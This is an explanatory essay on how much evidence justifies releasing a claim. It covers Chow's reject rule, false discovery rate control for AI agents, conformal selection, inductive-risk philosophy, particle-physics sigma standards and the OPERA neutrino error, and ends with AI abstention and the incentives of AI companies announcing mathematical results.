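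Review is the best choice for some band of p values only if its cost, c, is less than LW/(L + W). This limit is the expected loss from deciding without a review at the two-option threshold, where that loss is highest. In the example the limit is 50/15, or about 3.3, so a review with a cost of 4 would never be worthwhile.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the original version of this rule for machines that read printed characters. Worn type or electrical noise could make a character ambiguous, and Chow let the machine reject it instead of guessing. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) weighted the consequences of the machine's decisions and looked for the design with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) credited him with the general solution.

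Researchers now usually cite Chow's 1970 paper for the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes with equal error costs: a classifier answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and otherwise rejects the case. This is the formula above with L = W = 1. The cost of rejection, c, must then be below 0.5, which is the average cost of guessing at random, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains.

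Chow also considered making as few errors as possible for a given rate of rejection. This aim suits a laboratory that doesn't know what a review is worth but knows that its experts can check 20 papers this year. The laboratory should send them the 20 papers for which deciding without review would have the highest expected loss.

### What higher stakes change

The table shows what happens when both losses grow tenfold, for several costs of review.

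| L | W | c | Withhold at or below | Release at or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If reviewing a claim still counts as a loss of 1, higher stakes widen the band of claims worth reviewing at both ends. A claim that is 95% likely to be true could be released without review at ordinary stakes, where the expected loss is 0.5. At ten times the stakes, the expected loss is 5, so the laboratory should review the claim first. The laboratory could ignore a claim with a 5% chance of being true at ordinary stakes, but should review it at high stakes. High impact is therefore mainly a reason to check a claim, even one that most people would dismiss.

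This depends on c staying the same, which it may not. If experts need three months, patients keep taking the two drugs in the meantime, and the harm from that delay grows with the number of patients. In the third row of the table, c and the losses have both grown tenfold, so the thresholds are the same as at ordinary stakes. In the fourth, c has grown twentyfold, and the band is narrower than at ordinary stakes. If c passed 33.3, the band would vanish.

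Treating delay as part of c is also a little crude, because a delay does most of its harm when the claim is true. Nobody suffers from waiting for a false warning. Let c be just the reviewers' fee, then, and let d be the loss from delay if the claim is true. Review now has an expected loss of c + pd, and the thresholds become:

- release when p ≥ (L − c)/(L + d)
- withhold when p ≤ c/(W − d), provided d is smaller than W

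Suppose L = 100, W = 50, c = 1 and d = 20. The laboratory should release above about 0.83 and withhold below about 0.03. Compared with the second row of the table, delay greatly lowers the release threshold and hardly changes the withholding threshold. If L, W and d all grew in the same proportion, the release threshold would approach 100/120, or about 0.83, but never exceed it. A laboratory that is 90% sure of an urgent drug warning should therefore publish without waiting for the experts, however many patients are at risk.

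Publishing a theorem about fluids three months late harms few people, so d is small and thresholds near 0.02 and 0.99 are more appropriate. This is some reason to be stricter with mathematics than with medical warnings, although people tend to assume the opposite.

Doctors' choices follow a similar pattern. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study by Boyles and others that asked doctors about imaginary patients who had HIV and might also have tuberculosis. Boyles's team used the doctors' answers and the test's accuracy to calculate when a test would be useful. For a hospital patient in stable condition, the test was worth doing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%, and above 23% the doctor should start treatment without testing. The unstable patient could die if the test missed the disease, so the doctor needed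 much less evidence to act.

### Many claims at once

If a laboratory releases 700 claims, roughly the number of manuscripts in OpenAI's October batch, and each is 99% likely to be right, it should expect about seven to be false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 700 are right is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance that all are right, each claim would need to be about 99.993% likely to be right.

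Errors may not be independent, since several papers can rest on the same faulty lemma. There would still be seven false claims on average, but they would come in clusters, so a batch with none would be more likely.

Whether seven errors are too many depends on how they do harm. With L = 100 and c = 1, a claim with a 0.99 probability of being true only just qualifies for release. Releasing all 700 without review has an expected loss of 7 × 100 = 700, the same as the total for reviewing them all (700 × 1). So if each error does harm separately, the size of the batch is no reason to change the threshold. Batch size does matter if errors add to each other's harm. For example, readers who know that about seven papers are wrong, but not which, may distrust all 700. And if someone builds an argument on 20 of the results, there is an 18% chance that at least one is false.

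Statisticians traditionally handled this problem by limiting the chance of making even one error in a whole batch of findings. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often needlessly strict. It makes sense when one mistake would spoil the overall conclusion. But a company screening chemicals for possible drugs wants many good leads and can tolerate some bad ones, as long as there are too few to overwhelm the next round of tests. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false claims among those a researcher announces.

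Their procedure uses p-values. A p-value, which is different from the p in the formulas above, is the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong if there were no real effect, so small values favour the claim. To keep the false discovery rate below 5% in a batch of m claims, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The limit is 0.05 × 1/m for the smallest, 0.05 × 2/m for the next, and so on up to 0.05. The procedure then accepts the claim with the last p-value that is within its limit, and all the claims before it.

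Benjamini and Hochberg tried their new procedure on a trial that compared two treatments in 421 heart attack patients. In one group of 15 comparisons, the five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. Nine of the 15 met the usual 5% standard. The strict traditional method set a limit of 0.05/15, or 0.0033, for every comparison and accepted only three. The new procedure accepted four, because 0.0095 is below 0.05 × 4/15, or 0.0133. The fourth result, that fewer patients died, was the most important claim in the trial.

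If none of the 15 effects were real, a cut-off of 0.0095 would still let through an average of about 15 × 0.0095 = 0.14 of them by chance. Four got through, so chance accounts for at most about 0.14/4, or 3.6%, of what the researcher accepts. Raising the cut-off to 0.0201 to admit a fifth result would increase that figure to 6%, which is over the limit.

The same arithmetic applies to the laboratory that searched 400 pairs of drugs. If the kidney finding had a p-value of 0.001 and no other pair came close, the finding would fail, because the limit for the strongest result is 0.05/400, or 0.000125. If nine other pairs had p-values at least as small, all ten would pass. Chance alone would produce only 0.4 such results on average among 400 pairs, so most of the ten are probably real. The calculation requires the p-values of the other 399 pairs.

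### False discoveries by AI agents

AI agents that search for patterns seem to need this kind of control badly. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents look for habits in other AI models' behaviour, such as which dishes a model writes longer recipes for in French than in English, or when an image generator draws too many cats of a certain colour. The agents used existing methods, which let them decide for themselves whether they had found a pattern. The researchers then tried to replicate each claimed pattern with 100 new queries, and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the discoveries were false, depending on the method.

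Next they set aside half of each agent's queries for statistical tests of its claims and filtered the results with a relative of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The original procedure has a proof for independent tests, but an agent's claims are often related. The newer version replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is like the money held by someone who started with $1 and bet that the pattern is real, at odds that would be fair if it were not. To accept five patterns out of 20 candidates with a false discovery rate of 10%, each of the five bets must have grown to at least $40. The filter brought the rate down to around the 10% target, although some tasks still exceeded it. But it also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, which is a large loss if the missing discoveries matter. Madras and colleagues recovered some of this loss with their own method, which adjusts to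 the number of patterns the agent actually tests.

An agent that works continuously never has a complete batch of results to sort. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) gives such an agent a limited allowance for error. Each test uses up part of the allowance and each discovery restores some, so the standard becomes stricter after a run of failures. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the discoveries were false when the system accepted every result with a p-value below 0.05. With the allowance, about 1% were false, well under the target of 5%. Sargsyan also warns that no such correction helps if the agent's code reads the data meant to test its idea, because the p-value is then worthless. His remedy is to run the code in an environment that doesn't contain the test data.

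### Conformal selection

Conformal selection, a recent family of methods, uses a model's past mistakes to construct p-values for outputs that have none in the ordinary sense, such as mathematical proofs and AI-written X-ray reports.

Suppose experts have marked 1,000 of a model's answers and found 89 wrong. The p-value for a new answer depends on how many of those 89 the model gave with at least as much confidence. If there were two, the p-value is 3/90, or about 0.03 (both numbers go up by one to count the new answer). The model was seldom this confident when it was wrong, so the new answer is probably right. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is then applied to the p-values for the whole batch of new answers.

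Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, found that the ordinary procedure is much too strict here. Its limits allow for nearly every answer being wrong, but the marked sample shows that only about 9% are. The paper therefore relaxes the limits in proportion, which in this example means multiplying them by about 11.

The method was tested on answers from a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to a set of hard competition problems, MATH-L5. The target error rate was 5%, and 8.88% of the model's answers were wrong. The method accepted 75% of the answers, of which 4.97% were wrong. It kept 78% of the correct answers, whereas the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept fewer than one in a thousand.

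The method uses the model's stated confidence only to rank the answers, so the confidence doesn't have to be accurate. If the ranking is poor, the method accepts fewer answers, but the error rate does not rise above the target. Huang and colleagues saw this with a larger model on the same problems. Its overall error rate was 5.96%, but they had to discard almost half of its answers to get the rate below 5%, presumably because its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

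A laboratory may need a claim to be both correct and new. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal selection to outputs that must meet several conditions at once. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts the method to answers that arrive over time and lets the user reject an answer after accepting it.

All these methods count every error equally, which is a serious drawback when a few claims matter far more than the rest. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, weight each error by the harm it would do. The user can limit either the total expected harm from a batch or the average harm per released item. In one test, they chose drug candidates from a set of 906 and measured the harm of pursuing a molecule in vain by how hard it is to make. Their method kept this harm within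 the limits they set. It can also take benefits into account. For a limit on average harm, they prove that with plenty of data it is best to rank candidates by their expected harm above the limit divided by their expected benefit.

A batch with an average error rate of 5% can still contain a claim that has only an even chance of being true. If 699 of the claims are minor and one would change medical practice, the laboratory should take that one out of the batch and judge it by the thresholds for a single claim.

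Conformal selection also assumes that the marked answers and the new ones are alike. Nobody has a thousand marked solutions to famous open problems, and a model's record on competition problems is weak evidence of how it will do on Navier–Stokes. It would be better to draw the marked sample from the batch itself, as Huang and colleagues did. OpenAI could have asked experts to check a random 100 of its October manuscripts and used the results to decide which of the others to release.

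### Where the numbers come from

The thresholds are exact, but people usually have to guess the numbers that go into them. Chow assumed that the designer knew the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that his rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain mistakes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing the probabilities exactly is impossible in practice.

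The rule requires less precision than this suggests, because a laboratory only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the finding can be released whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But a threshold of 0.99 leaves very little room for error in estimating p. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in its claims but is right 95% of the time. With L = 100, each release has an expected loss of 5, which is five times the cost of the review that the laboratory skipped.

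Establishing that a model is right 99% of the time also takes a lot of checking. If experts check 100 randomly chosen claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%, since a model with that error rate would pass the test about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, they would have to check about 300 claims and find no errors. For a single unprecedented claim there is no such record, so p is somebody's judgement.

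The laboratory must also judge p for the exact claim it intends to announce. In the Navier–Stokes case, p was very high for the main theorem but lower for the claim that every lemma in the written proof is correct. A laboratory could reasonably release such a theorem at once and send the written proof for review.

The losses are even harder to agree on than the probabilities. De Rooij and colleagues report that expected-utility calculations put the threshold for treating one common form of tuberculosis at about a 2–3% probability of disease, yet most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability was below 20–50%. A threshold of 2.5% implies that failing to treat a sick person is 39 times as bad as treating a healthy one, while a threshold of 50% implies that the two are equally bad. The doctors had the medical facts roughly right, but they seem to have counted a death their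 treatment caused as worse than a death they failed to prevent. In a small study in Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

An AI company has the opposite temptation, to publish on too little evidence. Suppose that a false drug warning would do the company only 2 units of harm, in lost reputation, and that keeping quiet about a true one would do it 8, in lost credit and publicity. The company's own threshold is then 2/(2 + 8), or 0.20, although the threshold for patients is 0.67. Whenever p lies between these figures, the company gains by publishing and patients lose. The company can publish in such cases while sincerely believing that it has weighed the harms. A partial remedy would be for the company to write down its estimates of L, W and c before it knows what the model has found, and to publish them with the result, so that the people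 who bear the losses can dispute them.

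## Whether higher stakes call for stronger evidence

The threshold formulas are based on the assumption that whoever decides on release should weigh the harm a mistake would do. Many scientists would disagree, saying that their job is to find out how strong the evidence is, and that doctors, politicians or customers should deal with the consequences of being wrong. Philosophers have argued over this since the 1950s. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one because the evidence is never complete.

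### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument that the stakes do matter ("qua" means "as"). It goes like this:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
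4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from factory quality control. One is that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and the other is that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Anyone would want to be much surer about the drug.

He deliberately avoided some weaker arguments, such as that scientists have values because they choose which problems to study. A critic can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. But choosing a standard of evidence is part of the science. A researcher who uses the customary 5% significance level accepts a certain risk of error, even if she never thought about it.

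Step 4 of the argument covers both wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one. When wrongly rejecting a claim would do more harm, weak evidence can be enough, as with the kidney warning. The argument therefore doesn't show that higher stakes always call for stronger evidence, though people often read it that way.

Suppose a company thinks its model's proof of a famous conjecture is 97% likely to be correct, and wants to announce that the model has "resolved" the problem. By using that word, the company tells other people that they can stop working on the problem. Rudner seems right that the company cannot decide whether 97% is enough to justify the word without considering what happens if the proof is wrong.

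### Reporting a probability instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step. He argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to decide whether to act on it. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of evidence suits them all. If the proof is 97% likely to be correct, a doctoral student might sensibly drop the conjecture as a thesis topic, while a bank whose security depended on it would want to be surer. On this view, the company should announce the 97% probability and avoid the word "resolved".

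Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%. That hypothesis could be mistaken too, for example if only 80% of the model's similar proofs have turned out to be correct.

A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 97% confident is different from accepting a statement about one's confidence. A gambler, for example, can offer odds of 30 to 1 without holding any theory about those odds. This is a good answer for private beliefs, but it is less convincing for a company that has to choose a figure, decide how carefully to check it, and publish it for strangers to rely on. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was faulty, but repairs it partly by appealing to this difference between private and public decisions.

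Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they have a probability to report. Her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discussed studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as cancer will sometimes exaggerate the danger, and one who counts none will sometimes miss it, so the choice between these policies affects the final probability.

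In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how earlier philosophers tried to keep values out of science by separating how scientists come up with an idea from how they justify it. Reading the slides is part of the justification, so that separation does not keep values out of the reading.

People who check AI proofs make similar choices when they decide whether an unexplained step is a gap or merely brief, whether approval by another AI system counts as a check, and when to stop looking for errors. If they were lenient about doubtful steps, 97% is too high, and readers can't tell from the figure whether they were. Douglas argued that values may influence how much uncertainty a scientist tolerates but may never take the place of evidence, so her argument does not allow values to decide whether a step is valid.

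Gregor Betz defended the older ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, for example by giving a range or saying only that something is possible. A well-hedged claim can be as certain as the ordinary facts everyone relies on, so the scientist no longer has to weigh the risk of being wrong. Instead of "resolved", the company could write: "Our model has produced a proof. Lean has accepted this formal version of the theorem. Two specialists have read the first 40 pages and found no errors." People with very different values could accept all three sentences.

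This is probably the most useful reply for a laboratory, because the hedged version also tells readers more than a bare percentage. But somebody still has to choose which facts to mention. A true sentence about Lean can make readers think a computer has checked the written proof, as happened with Navier–Stokes. Even a carefully hedged announcement may lead a student to abandon the problem. The company should therefore still consider the stakes when it decides whether to announce the result and what to put in the headline, but not when it estimates the probability that the proof is correct.

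### Costly mistakes and surprising claims

A claim can need more evidence because a mistake would have serious consequences, or because the claim was unlikely to begin with. Both reasons often apply to famous claims, so people tend to treat them as one.

A low prior probability (the probability before the new evidence comes in) can make a large difference by itself. Suppose a laboratory has a test that 95% of true claims pass and 5% of false ones pass. A pass is then 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem says to multiply the prior odds by this number:

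odds after the test = odds before the test × 19

The laboratory tests two claims, and a mistake about either would do the same small amount of harm. The first claim is that a new antibiotic has the same side effect as its close chemical relatives, and its prior probability is 50%. A pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%. The second claim is that the antibiotic reverses baldness, and its prior probability is 1 in 1,000. A pass raises the odds from 1:999 to 19:999, a probability of 1.9%. The baldness claim would have to pass four independent tests of this kind before its probability exceeded 95%.

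The consequences of a mistake matter only after this calculation, when the laboratory decides whether 95% is high enough. Keeping the two steps separate helps the laboratory avoid counting surprise twice. If it has already used the low prior to work out that a claim is 95% likely, it should not then demand 99% because the claim is surprising. It should demand 99% only if a mistake would be serious enough.

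OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed strong evidence both because it was surprising and because an error would have had serious consequences. A proof of something everyone already believes may have an unsurprising conclusion, but its argument can still be wrong.

### The sigma standards in particle physics

Particle physicists have rules about how much evidence justifies which word. They measure evidence in standard deviations, or sigmas (σ), where 1σ is the typical size of a chance variation. If existing theory is right, chance produces an excess of 3σ or more about once in 740 tries, and an excess of 5σ or more about once in 3.5 million. By convention, a 3σ result counts as "evidence" for something new and a 5σ result as a "discovery". *Discovering the Significance of 5σ* (Lyons, 2013) notes that journals are very reluctant to let authors use "discovery" in a title,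 abstract or conclusion for a result below 5σ.

The high bar is mainly a response to past mistakes. Many 3σ and 4σ effects disappeared when physicists collected more data, partly because physicists look in many places at once, as the imaginary laboratory did with its 400 pairs of drugs. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), the 5σ rule began mainly as a crude allowance for searching in many places, and many physicists who use it today do not know that.

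Another danger is systematic error, a fault in the equipment or analysis that pushes every measurement the same way. If a 5σ result depends mostly on an estimate of such errors, and the physicists estimated them at half their true size, the result is really only 2.5σ, which chance would produce about 20,000 times as often as a 5σ result. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives doubts about these estimates as another reason for the 5σ rule, and suggests that chance alone stops being a plausible explanation nearer 3σ, provided physicists have allowed for the number of places they searched.

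These are all reasons to think that a 3σ claim is more likely to be false than it looks. None of them is about harm. The sigma level also ignores the prior probability, so a fixed bar is too low for surprising claims and too high for expected ones. Lyons wanted physicists to stop requiring 5σ for everything. He suggested levels that vary with how surprising a claim is, how great its impact would be, how many places the physicists searched and how serious systematic errors might be. Some of his suggestions were:

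| Search | Surprise | Impact | Places to look | Systematic errors | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | Low | One | No | 3σ |
| Odd magnetism of the muon | Yes | High | One | Yes | 4σ |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Many masses | Medium | 5σ |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous number | Yes | 7σ |
| Supersymmetry (an unseen partner for every known particle) | Yes | Very high | Very many | Yes | 7σ |
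| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | One | Yes | Above 8σ |

Lyons offered these numbers to start a discussion and did not derive them from a formula. Most of his argument supports requiring a higher level for more surprising findings. His argument for raising it with impact is weaker, since he never works out how much harm a false discovery would do. He lists 7σ for gravitational waves mainly because they could appear at any time and in many forms, even though nobody would be surprised to find them.

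He also gave an example in which the sigma level is misleading. Suppose existing theory predicts 1 event in an experiment and a new theory predicts 10. The physicists see 10, as the new theory predicts, which is a 5.2σ result. Then they run the experiment for ten times as long, so that the predictions become 10 and 100, and they see 31. This is still a 5.3σ departure from the old theory, but 31 is so far below 100 that the data favour the old theory over the new one by a factor of about 100 million. A high sigma level shows that something is wrong with the old prediction, but not that the proposed alternative is right. The real explanation may be something else, such as faulty equipment.

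### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

OPERA, a large detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory about 730 km away. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that they were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would, on a trip that takes light about 2.4 milliseconds. This would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. The team had timed thousands of neutrinos over three years and put the total uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds. The discrepancy was about six times that, a 6σ result.

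The team had looked for a mistake for months without finding one. It posted a preprint and presented the measurement at CERN, but called the result an anomaly, offered no theory to explain it, and asked other physicists to check and repeat the work. Some members thought even this was premature and kept their names off the preprint.

In the autumn, CERN sent the neutrinos in much shorter pulses to test whether the shape of the original long pulses had caused the effect. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. But the new test used the same timing equipment, and in February 2012 the team reported a badly connected fibre-optic cable between a GPS receiver and the detector's main clock. The fault made neutrinos seem to arrive about 70 nanoseconds early, and a smaller fault in the clock partly offset it. ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same underground laboratory, then found that neutrinos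 travelled at the speed of light, within measurement error.

A stricter sigma level would not have prevented this mistake. The neutrinos would have seemed to arrive early whether they were faster than light or the clock was wrong. More data from the same clock could raise the sigma level but not distinguish between these explanations, which separate equipment could do. Similarly, a company learns little by asking a model to check its own proof ten times, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

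Publishing OPERA's result seems defensible despite the error, since the team had run out of obvious things to check and hardly anyone outside physics would act on the result. It met the usual standard for a discovery, although it fell short of the level Lyons later suggested. The hedged wording was accurate, and the request for help brought theoretical objections and new measurements. But the team itself found the faulty cable, and could have done so before the announcement. Newspapers around the world asked whether Einstein had been wrong, theorists wrote many papers about an effect that did not exist, and two of the team's leaders resigned. A drug warning with a similarly hidden error could have done much more harm.

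### What waiting costs

Delaying an important result for more checks usually harms other researchers, who keep working on a question that already has an answer, even if OPERA's critics could say that a few more months of checking would have harmed nobody in that case.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI could hardly have known that Steven Miller was the person to ask about the citations in its sphere-packing paper, and Anders Hansen's group could compare the Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code only because both were public. A company that withholds a finding until its own staff can find no more mistakes may still miss errors that outsiders would catch.

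Terence Tao, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), observed that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas, which would do serious long-term damage to the field. A rule that requires long private checking could make this worse by giving researchers another reason to work in secret.

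These harms are a reason to keep delays short and to share the evidence, but they do not justify overstating a result. A laboratory that wants to help others can publish early and say plainly what it has not checked, as OPERA did.

### When the company sets its own bar

As with the kidney warning, a company that weighs only its own gains and losses will tend to require too little evidence. Other people also do most of the checking, and Scientific American reported that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. The Leiden Declaration warned of a strong commercial incentive to overstate what AI products can do. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the mathematicians behind it, told AFP that the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment in "a competition to the death", according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe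 hype’ on AI capabilities*.

Reputation should push the other way, because a company that announces false results will look foolish. But the race to publish first can easily outweigh this. Suppose that being first with a true result is worth 100 units to a company, and that its claim is 90% likely to be true. A month of outside review would catch any error, but there is a 30% chance that a rival would publish first. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27 units. If a false announcement would damage the company's reputation by 50 units, the expected loss from announcing now is only 0.1 × 50 = 5 units. The company will announce now, and would wait only if the reputational loss exceeded 270 units.

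Now suppose a false claim would also waste 500 units of other people's work. The expected loss from announcing rises to 55, about twice the loss from waiting, but only 5 of it falls on the company. The 27 that the company would lose by waiting is hardly a loss to others, since a rival would get the credit.

Competition affects more than companies. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also published in a hurry, and Buckmaster called their Euler write-up "AI slop", according to Mint. He said they would have preferred to spend weeks making it readable. Competition can also raise standards, because rivals have strong reason to look for each other's mistakes, but they do this checking after the announcement.

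Reputation has affected OpenAI's conduct. In the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, the company withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there criticised it. It had also lost an important supporter, Tao. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months before, but now saw companies as racing to build powerful AI whatever its value to society.

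OpenAI had a Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem before it announced the result, which is much stronger evidence than most human mathematicians offer. A false theorem would have quickly embarrassed the company, and a computer could do the checking. Its releases were weaker on readability and citations, where the company had little to lose and other people had to do the work. A conflict of interest probably does the most damage in areas like these, so outsiders who want to correct for it should look there first.

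In the best-known protest against the race, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, published a letter on 11 September 2026, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving famous problems is mainly a means to understanding, and that companies can damage the field by treating these problems as a benchmark. They complained that companies announce solutions "in a rush", leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a signatory, compared this to dropping someone on the summit of Everest by air, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

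More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, but it also had critics. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but objected to ranking understanding above problem-solving, which many mathematicians, himself included, care about most. He disclosed that OpenAI had given him free early access to its models but had never paid him.

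Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, so building on formally verified machine proofs would just give them more tools. His employer has an obvious interest in this view, although his point about existing practice is fair. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, replied on the same site that nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' aims, and that universities had themselves spent decades rewarding researchers for the number of papers they produced. Academics who set their own standards of evidence therefore also have a conflict of interest, though usually with less money at stake.

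The signatories had also acted in haste. Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely, but said the situation was too urgent to wait. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, found this ironic in a letter about rushed announcements. But a rushed open letter creates much less work for other people than a rushed 166-page proof, because the letter states an opinion.

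The letter's complaints suggest that a correct theorem can still be unready for publication because nobody has explained it or traced its sources, but the letter does not propose a rule for when to release a result. If mathematicians mainly want understanding, they lose little when a company takes a few extra weeks to explain a proof and trace its sources, though they lose more if the company keeps the proof's existence secret in the meantime.

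## When the AI system itself should decline to make a claim

A laboratory has fewer doubtful findings to judge if its AI system does not claim them. Researchers call it abstention when a system gives no answer because its support for one is too weak. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers, together show how well abstention works. Neither number means much alone, because a system can avoid all mistakes by answering nothing.

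Suppose a model attempts ten questions and reports its confidence in each answer. Its six right answers have confidences of 98%, 95%, 93%, 90%, 80% and 70%, and its four wrong answers have confidences of 84%, 60%, 45% and 30%. The table shows the results if it answers only when its confidence is above a given threshold.

| Minimum confidence | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
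|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 50% | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 75% | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 85% | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Here, raising the bar to 50% removes two answers, both wrong. Each step after that removes one wrong answer and one right one. Whether those further steps are worthwhile depends on the same two losses, L and W, as the decision to release.

Abstention can prevent a mistake only when the model has some sign that its answer may be wrong. If the model had given its wrong answer 99% confidence instead of 84%, that answer would have been among its four most confident, and the selective risk at 40% coverage would have been 25%.

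### What a missing answer can mean

A laboratory needs to know why the system did not answer. Suppose the laboratory asks whether a blood-pressure drug and an antibiotic damage the kidneys when taken together. The system might reply "I do not know" because the records contain too few patients who took both. In that case, the laboratory should look for more records.

If the system replies that the evidence conflicts, more records of the same kind may not help. For example, one group of hospitals may show a doubled risk and another no increase. Someone then has to find out how the hospitals differ, perhaps in the doses they prescribe.

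A reply of "I will not say" means the system is refusing because of a rule. For example, the laboratory may have told it not to explain how to poison someone with the two drugs. The system may have a good answer, and new evidence will not change its reply, so the next step is for whoever is responsible for the rule to decide whether it should apply.

A blank answer can also mean that the software broke. In a test in June 2026, described below, server errors caused one system to return nothing on a problem that the organisers thought it would probably have solved.

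### Abstention on published science

In February 2026, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, described a system that checks a scientific claim against written evidence and abstains if its confidence is too low. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. It marks at least one as critical, which means that the claim fails without it. For the kidney claim, one condition is that patients on both drugs had more kidney failure, and another is that the comparison group took the blood-pressure drug alone.
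2. A smaller model compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence. It estimates the probability that the sentence supports the condition and the probability that it contradicts it, and the system keeps the highest score of each kind.
3. A condition counts as contradicted if its contradiction score passes a fixed threshold. It counts as supported if only its support score does, and as missing evidence if neither does.
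4. The system rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and accepts it if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise it answers "not enough information".
5. For each critical condition, the system takes the difference between the support and contradiction scores. The largest difference is its confidence in the whole answer. If this is below a level that the user sets, the system abstains.

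In step 3, when one sentence strongly supports a condition and another strongly contradicts it, the system counts the condition as contradicted and rejects the claim, although it would be more accurate to say that the evidence conflicts. Abdaljalil and colleagues chose this rule because they regard accepting an unsupported claim as the worst mistake.

Step 5 is harder to defend. Suppose a claim has three critical conditions, with differences of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02. Step 5 sets the system's confidence at 0.95, the largest of the three, even though the evidence has little bearing on the other two conditions. Using the smallest difference would be more cautious.

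The researchers tried the system with six language models, from the small Flan-T5-large to GPT-5.2, on two collections of questions. SciFact contains scientific claims, each with evidence sentences that people selected. PubMedQA contains medical questions to answer yes, no or maybe from a research paper's summary. For these questions the system used a looser version of step 4, in which one supported critical condition was enough for a "yes" if the evidence contradicted none of the others.

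| Test | Error at full coverage | Error at 90% coverage | Error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all six models | 60–61% | 55–56% | 50–51% |
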